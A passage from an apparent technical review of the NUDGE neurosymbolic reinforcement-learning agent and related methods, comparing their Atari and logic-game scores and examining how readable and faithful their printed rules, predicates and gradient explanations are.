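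The supplied rules also put NUDGE at a disadvantage. Shindo and colleagues deliberately didn't tell GPT-4o that the player can punch monkeys, shoot enemies or jump over barrels, because they wanted to see whether BlendRL's neural half could make up for missing knowledge. The resulting Seaquest rules cover surfacing and fetching divers, but not firing. BlendRL could learn to shoot through its neural policy, whereas NUDGE had no such policy. NUDGE's terrible Seaquest score is therefore partly a result of the experiment's design. The comparison is a fair test of what BlendRL adds to incomplete rules, but it shows little about how well NUDGE could play with good ones.

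#### Memory

BlendRL also changes how the program stores its rules. NUDGE uses a table with an entry for every combination of a grounded rule and a possible fact. With C grounded rules and G facts, its memory use grows in proportion to C × G. BlendRL stores a graph that links each rule only to the facts it uses, so its memory use grows in proportion to C + G. For 1,000 grounded rules and 500 facts, C × G is 500,000 and C + G is 1,500.

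Adding objects to a game increases both C and G. Training increases memory use further because the program plays many copies of the game in parallel to collect varied experience. On Seaquest, Shindo and colleagues could fit at most 100 copies on a 40-gigabyte graphics processor with the table, but more than 500 with the graph. They consider this reduction in memory use essential to BlendRL's success. NUDGE's developers had made a similar complaint about NLRL.

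#### Learning speed

In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) tested how much agents learn in only 300,000 steps. Their method, RAEL, learns decision trees over objects and relations, and requests expert advice in states where its choice of action is uncertain. They used versions of Kangaroo and Seaquest with some threats removed, such as thrown coconuts and missiles.

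| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Neural PPO | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BlendRL | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NUDGE | 0.0 | 20.2 ± 18.55 |
| RAEL | 55 | 110 |

Golivand and colleagues attribute NUDGE's failure on Kangaroo to its lack of direct structure learning, meaning that it doesn't learn the form of its rules as it plays. That may be right, but they don't say where NUDGE's rules came from. If they used the guided search with a PPO agent trained for the same 300,000 steps, the search would have been guided by an agent that scored zero.

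The test is also very short. BlendRL's own experiments used 20 million steps, and after that much training BlendRL was the best agent by a wide margin. RAEL could also ask an expert for advice, up to three times on Kangaroo and five on Seaquest. So the result shows that NUDGE learns more slowly than an agent that can ask for help, but it is weak evidence of how well NUDGE eventually plays.

### Making the game easier

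Making a game harder is an ambiguous test of whether an agent can cope with change. NUDGE's score fell on GetOut+, for example, but perhaps only because five enemies are harder to avoid than one. Blüml and colleagues therefore altered the memory of Atari games to make them easier, or at least no harder for a person, and tested agents trained on the originals. In one version of Freeway, all the cars stand still, which should make the game trivial for an agent that has learned to cross the road for the right reasons.

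The deep agents mostly did worse on the changed games. IMPALA, the neural agent that held up best, lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games. About 130 people, not chosen for their gaming skill, practiced the original games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. They did better on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. The clearest exception was Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts that stop working when the game changes.

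Agents that work with objects did somewhat better. SCoBots, which use readable decision trees, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games, although they too failed badly on some. This study did not include NUDGE.

Emunds and colleagues filled that gap in 2026 while introducing NEXUS, a method that uses readable rules to choose between neural skills such as "rescue divers" and "surface". They trained agents on the normal versions of Kangaroo and Seaquest and then removed all the threats. They took the SCoBots scores from earlier papers.

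| Agent | Kangaroo, normal | Kangaroo, no threats | Seaquest, normal | Seaquest, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural PPO | 550 ± 354 | 150 ± 212 | 915 ± 101 | 0 ± 0 |
| SCoBots | 2,777 ± 1,332 | 0 ± 0 | 1,055 ± 272 | 0 ± 0 |
| NUDGE | 1,522 ± 662 | 1,967 ± 291 | 47 ± 23 | 113 ± 100 |
| BlendRL | 1,956 ± 888 | 1,944 ± 301 | 2,139 ± 1,636 | 24,756 ± 29,438 |
| NEXUS, symbolic version | 1,030 ± 553 | 449 ± 147 | 2,229 ± 173 | 9,417 ± 4,363 |

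On Kangaroo, NUDGE's score didn't collapse as PPO's did, though the spreads are too wide to be sure that it improved. Object descriptions can't explain the difference, because the PPO agent received them too. Readability alone can't explain it either, since SCoBots are readable and scored zero.

The Seaquest result is less impressive. NUDGE's score more than doubled in the version without enemies, but only from 47 to 113, and both numbers are below the 215.5 that Shindo and colleagues list for random play (on a different implementation of the game). With so low a score, NUDGE had little to lose from the change. PPO's drop to zero is partly built into the test, because removing the enemies removes the points for shooting them. The number of divers collected is a fairer measure. NUDGE went from 4.1 to 7.3, and PPO from 6.7 to 4.7. This still favors NUDGE, but by much less than the scores do.

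Emunds and colleagues attribute most of the robustness of NUDGE and BlendRL to "extensive hard-coded logic" and specific valuation functions. They give the example of a Seaquest rule that makes the submarine fire when it is facing a visible enemy at the same depth. With no enemies in the water, that rule never applies, and the rules for fetching divers still work. Because a person has already specified when to fire, the agent has no opportunity to learn a shortcut instead.

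They don't explain how they obtained NUDGE's rules, but somebody almost certainly supplied them. One sign is the remark about hard-coding. Another is that the printed Seaquest policy has an `up_air` rule that also appears, under the same name, in the set GPT-4o wrote for BlendRL. The Kangaroo result is therefore good evidence that sensible rules keep working when the game changes, but none of these experiments clearly tested whether NUDGE's search would find such rules on Atari.

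## Are NUDGE's rules and explanations understandable to people?

Delfosse and colleagues print the trained policies for their three logic games, which contain 19 rules in all. They report no study of whether people understand the rules, so the best available test is to read them and see whether they make sense.

### The GetOut policy

| Weight | Action | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.574 | jump | an enemy is close to the agent |
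| 0.315 | left, to the key | the agent lacks the key and is to the right of it |
| 0.296 | left, to the door | the agent has the key and the door is to its left |
| 0.291 | right, to the key | the agent lacks the key and is to the left of it |
| 0.562 | right, to the door | the agent has the key and is to the left of the door |

These rules are easy to follow, and anyone who knows the game could predict roughly how the agent will play. A reader can also spot a weakness in the jump rule. It ignores which side the enemy is on, so the agent will jump for an enemy already behind it.

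The weights are harder to read. They matter when two rules apply at once, because each weight scales its rule's support. Suppose the agent has the key, the door is to its right and an enemy approaches. If the other conditions are certain, going right has a support of 0.562, and jumping has more support only if `closeby` is above 0.98. When the agent is still heading right to get the key, `closeby` only has to exceed 0.51. The printed policy therefore makes the agent much less likely to jump on the way to the door, which few readers would notice without doing the arithmetic.

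Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, remove such fractions. They train a network whose nodes act as soft versions of "and" and "or". They then delete every connection that makes no difference to the agent's behavior and round the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6, so that each condition must be true, must be false or doesn't matter. If the best policy never needs to choose at random, the result is an ordinary logic program without weights, which a person can edit and turn back into a network. The method needs no mode declarations either. But when the input is complicated, such as an image-like grid, it invents predicates, as NLRL does, and someone has to work out what they mean.

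### Rules that don't match their names

Names like `right_go_get_key` make the policies look clearer than they are. Delfosse and colleagues added these names for clarity, and in the formal version the action is just `right(1)`. The name is a person's interpretation of the rule, and the rule's body determines when it applies.

In 3Fishes, where the agent should eat the smaller fish and dodge the bigger one, the two can disagree. Here are two of the six rules, with A for the agent and F for the other fish:

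```
0.601  up_to_eat(X)     :- type(A,agent), type(F,fish), on_left(F,A), is_bigger_than(F,A).
0.445  down_to_dodge(X) :- type(A,agent), type(F,fish), on_left(F,A), is_bigger_than(F,A).
```

We need to know the order of the arguments to read these rules. In GetOut, Delfosse and colleagues translate `on_right(O2,O1)`, where O2 is the key, as "the key is on the right of the agent". If `is_bigger_than` works the same way, the agent following the first rule moves up to eat a fish that is bigger than itself.

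Perhaps this predicate takes its arguments in the opposite order. That would fix `up_to_eat` but break `down_to_dodge`, because the two rules have identical bodies, so at least one of the names must be wrong. My best guess is that `up_to_eat` is a second dodging rule, since moving up can also get the agent out of a bigger fish's way.

Two other rules look wrong too:

- `right_to_eat` has the highest weight in the policy, 0.779. It applies when a smaller fish is to the agent's left, so the agent swims away from its food.
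- `left_to_eat` applies when any fish is close and to the agent's left. It has no condition about size, so it can send the agent towards the bigger fish.

Reversing the arguments of both `on_left` and `on_right` would correct the direction in `right_to_eat` but make the direction in `left_to_eat` wrong. Both directions make sense only if the two predicates use opposite argument orders. NUDGE's average score on 3Fishes was close to zero, so some of the rules are quite possibly bad.

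The Loot policy is easier to understand because every rule moves the agent in the direction its name suggests. The door rules have weights from 0.732 to 0.995 and the key rules from 0.268 to 0.508, so the agent prioritizes opening a door over fetching another key.

The predicate `have_key` is confusing because it applies to the agent in GetOut but to the door in Loot, as if the door had the key. According to the README of the *NUDGE* code, Loot contains two pairs of keys and doors, so `have_key(door)` probably means that the agent holds the key to that door. This is a sensible check, but a reader has to guess the meaning or look up the Python function.

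### Explaining a single move

The rules are the same at every moment, so Delfosse and colleagues use gradients to explain individual moves. For each fact about the current frame, they calculate how much a small change in its value would change the value of each action atom. They treat the facts with large gradients as the reasons for the move.

In the paper's GetOut example, the agent goes right, and the facts with large gradients include that it doesn't have the key and that the key is to its right. This explanation is clear and agrees with the rule.

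But a gradient doesn't measure how strongly a fact supports a decision. The value of a rule's body is a product, so the gradient for each fact is the product of all the others. Take the jump rule with the values from the earlier example:

| Fact | Value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| obj1 is the agent | 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| obj2 is an enemy | 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| obj1 and obj2 are close | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |

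The least certain fact gets the highest score. Including the rule's weight would scale all three gradients equally, so the order would stay the same. If the enemy were so far away that `closeby` was 0, and the other two facts were certain, `closeby` would have a gradient of 1 and the others would have 0. These scores are useful for showing what would make the agent jump, but they are a bad explanation of why it jumped. A common alternative is to multiply each gradient by the fact's value, but that doesn't help here because all three facts get 0.144.

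When every condition of a rule is nearly certain, the gradients are nearly equal, and the explanation only lists the rule's conditions. Delfosse and colleagues point out that a person can also look directly at the selected rule and the values of its atoms. This seems like the better explanation for most purposes.

The gradients also leave out how one action's value affects the probability of the others. They cover only the value of an action atom before the final softmax, so the explanation for going right can't include the absence of a nearby enemy, even though an enemy nearby would have made the agent more likely to jump.

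The researchers applied the same method to a neural agent in the same frame. These inputs scored highest:

- the key's horizontal position (1.22)
- the key's horizontal velocity (1.21)
- the enemy's vertical velocity (1.10)
- the door's horizontal position (0.77)

The NUDGE paper objects that the agent's own horizontal position should rank near the top and that the key's velocity is irrelevant. It concludes that NUDGE produces better explanations than neural agents.

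A single frame is very little evidence for such a general claim. It is also unclear whether the explanation or the policy is at fault. If the network really does depend on the key's velocity, the explanation is accurate. The comparison also gives NUDGE an advantage, because NUDGE receives ready-made relations such as "the key is to the right", while the network has to work out the relations from coordinates.

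### What the predicates mean

Readers will assume that `left_of` in a rule has its ordinary meaning, but the agent acts on whatever number the valuation function returns. Shindo and colleagues found that "left of" needs different definitions in Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing.

Even a hand-written function can fail to match its name. A plot of BlendRL's function for `close_by_enemy` in Seaquest showed that it gave almost the same value wherever the enemy was. The NUDGE policy for Seaquest that Emunds and colleagues printed has a predicate with the same name in its rules for evading enemies. If it uses the same function, the predicate barely distinguishes near enemies from distant ones.

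GRAIL learns the definitions of spatial predicates while playing, with guidance from a language model:

1. GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet writes a general definition of each relation as Python code.
2. Each predicate gets a small neural network, which takes the horizontal and vertical offset between two objects and returns a degree of truth.
3. The agent plays a version of the game without enemies, where it gets rewards only for the main goals. Training adjusts the networks to earn more reward, but penalizes them for disagreeing with the language model's definitions on a 49-by-49 grid of offsets.
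4. The researchers freeze the networks and train the rest of the agent on the full game.

The penalty is

```
(1 − γ · t/T) · c · L
```

where L is the average disagreement, c sets the strength of the penalty, and t is the number of training steps completed out of T. The parameter γ controls how fast the penalty fades. If γ is 1, the penalty is gone by the end of training, and if γ is 0, it never fades. Shindo and colleagues include the penalty because reward alone doesn't guarantee that a predicate keeps its intended meaning. The agent might, for example, swap "left" and "right".

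The table gives average returns in the versions without enemies.

| Definitions of the predicates | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 3,683 ± 29 | 983 ± 93 |
| Written by GPT-4o, unchanged | 1,112 ± 40 | 783 ± 63 |
| Written by Claude, unchanged | 910 ± 63 | 559 ± 46 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 ± 372 | 953 ± 14 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 ± 131 | 874 ± 40 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 ± 36 | 981 ± 162 |

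On Kangaroo, the agent needed both the language model's guidance and its own experience. But on Seaquest, learning from reward alone worked about as well as GRAIL, perhaps because the ordinary meaning of "left of" is good enough there.

There is a trade-off between earning reward and preserving the predicates' meanings. A strong penalty keeps the predicates close to generic definitions that don't suit the game, and a weak one lets them drift. In Kangaroo, the agents reached more goals as their definitions moved away from the language model's. Some drift was useful, as in Skiing, where GRAIL with Claude learned that "left of a flag" should mean to the left of it and still uphill, because the skier has to steer before reaching the flag.

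Other changes made the predicates misleading. Some agents in Kangaroo learned a `left_of_ladder` predicate that was also true near an unrelated ladder on another platform. Their `on_ladder` favored the top platform even for ladders lower down, probably because reaching the top earns a large reward. These agents still got reasonable returns, so a good score doesn't show that a predicate means what its name suggests.

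A good score also doesn't show that the agent is pursuing the game's goal. In the full version of Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest return, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 times for BlendRL with hand-written definitions. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest return, 4,706, but never completed a rescue of all six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o completed 1.05 such rescues per game.

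GRAIL is also somewhat less transparent than NUDGE, because it replaces each readable Python function with a neural network. The loss is modest because each network has only two inputs, so a person can plot the whole function and see where it is true.

### Larger games

Five rules are easy to keep in mind, but a complicated game may need many more. Emunds and colleagues argue that policies like NUDGE's become unreadable as they grow, and they designed NEXUS, their mix of rules and neural skills, to avoid this. Each skill has its own reward function, and the rules choose a skill afresh at every step. For Seaquest, the rules are:

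1. If the oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

A second version of NEXUS uses rules to narrow the options, and a neural network picks from those that remain. Emunds and colleagues compare both versions with NUDGE by counting rules, conditions and the average number of checks needed to reach a decision.

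| Policy for Seaquest | Rules | Conditions | Checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, rules only | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, rules and neural choice | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

NEXUS's rules are clearly shorter, but the counts leave out its skills, which are neural networks. If the submarine turns left, NUDGE's rules can show that it was aiming at an enemy on that side, while NEXUS's rules show only that it was fighting. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this and say their claims concern why the agent chooses a skill, not how it carries the skill out.

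The counts are also better for the version with the neural choice, although its developers describe it as less interpretable than the version with only rules. The counts are therefore a poor measure of how well people can understand the whole agent, since they improve when a neural network takes over part of the decision.

The figure of 23.56 checks also has problems. It assumes the program goes through NUDGE's rules from top to bottom and stops at the first one that applies. To apply the third rule, for example, the program must make six checks, one for the single condition in each of the first two rules and four for the conditions in the third. Averaging these totals over the 16 rules gives 23.56.

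NUDGE evaluates all its rules together and weighs them against each other. For example, its Seaquest policy has an `up_evade` rule and a `down_evade` rule with identical conditions: an enemy is visible, close and at the same depth. If the program stopped at the first rule that applied, it would never reach `down_evade`. In NUDGE, the choice between the two rules depends on their weights. But Emunds and colleagues print the policy without them, so a reader can't tell whether the submarine will go up or down.

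The count is too high even for a sequential program. It includes every condition of a failed rule, although the program could stop checking at the first false one. If the first condition of each failed rule were false, the average would drop to 10.4. NEXUS's count does allow for early stopping.

Counting conditions may also exaggerate how hard the policy is to read, since many of the rules are near-copies for different directions. The 16 rules cover five behaviours: surfacing, aiming, firing, evading and fetching divers. A reader who understands the rule for swimming up to a diver will easily understand the one for swimming down. Only an experiment with people could show how much this helps, and Emunds and colleagues leave a user study of NEXUS for future work.

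### Using readable policies to find shortcuts

Readable policies are useful if they help people find faults that they would otherwise miss. The best example from Delfosse's group comes from SCoBots, which are agents with readable decision trees. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) introduced SCoBots in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

A SCoBot turns each frame into objects and then into relations, such as the distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree. When they inspected a tree for Pong, they found the shortcut mentioned earlier, in which the agent follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, and the vertical positions of the paddle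 and ball have a correlation above 99%.

The researchers then hid the opponent, which kept playing. The scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary deep agents fell to the level of random play. Importance maps had not revealed this reliance on the opponent, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. Delfosse concludes on his TU Darmstadt page that "heatmaps are not enough".

This is a strong example because the tree led the researchers to a problem that nobody had noticed in a well-known game. But the tree describes only the SCoBot. The researchers tested the explanation it suggested by changing the game, which gave evidence that deep agents had a similar weakness.

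Readability also made the repair simple. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects and retrained the agent, which could then play both versions of Pong. They also corrected Kangaroo agents that stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys, by adding a reward for getting closer to the joey. That fault was easier to find because anyone watching the game could see it.

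A decision tree isn't always easy to understand, though. Emunds and colleagues print a SCoBots tree for Pong with dozens of nested comparisons. One of them subtracts the opponent's vertical position from the ball's horizontal position, and some comparisons lead to the same action whichever way they turn out. Every step is visible, but it is hard to tell what the agent is trying to do. NUDGE's named relations are an advantage here, since a rule that moved the paddle up because the opponent was higher would be easy to spot.

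The NUDGE paper suggests that readable rules could help people discover biases and misalignments in trained agents, but it gives no example. Its 3Fishes policy could have been one, since half of the rules look suspicious, but the paper doesn't comment on them.
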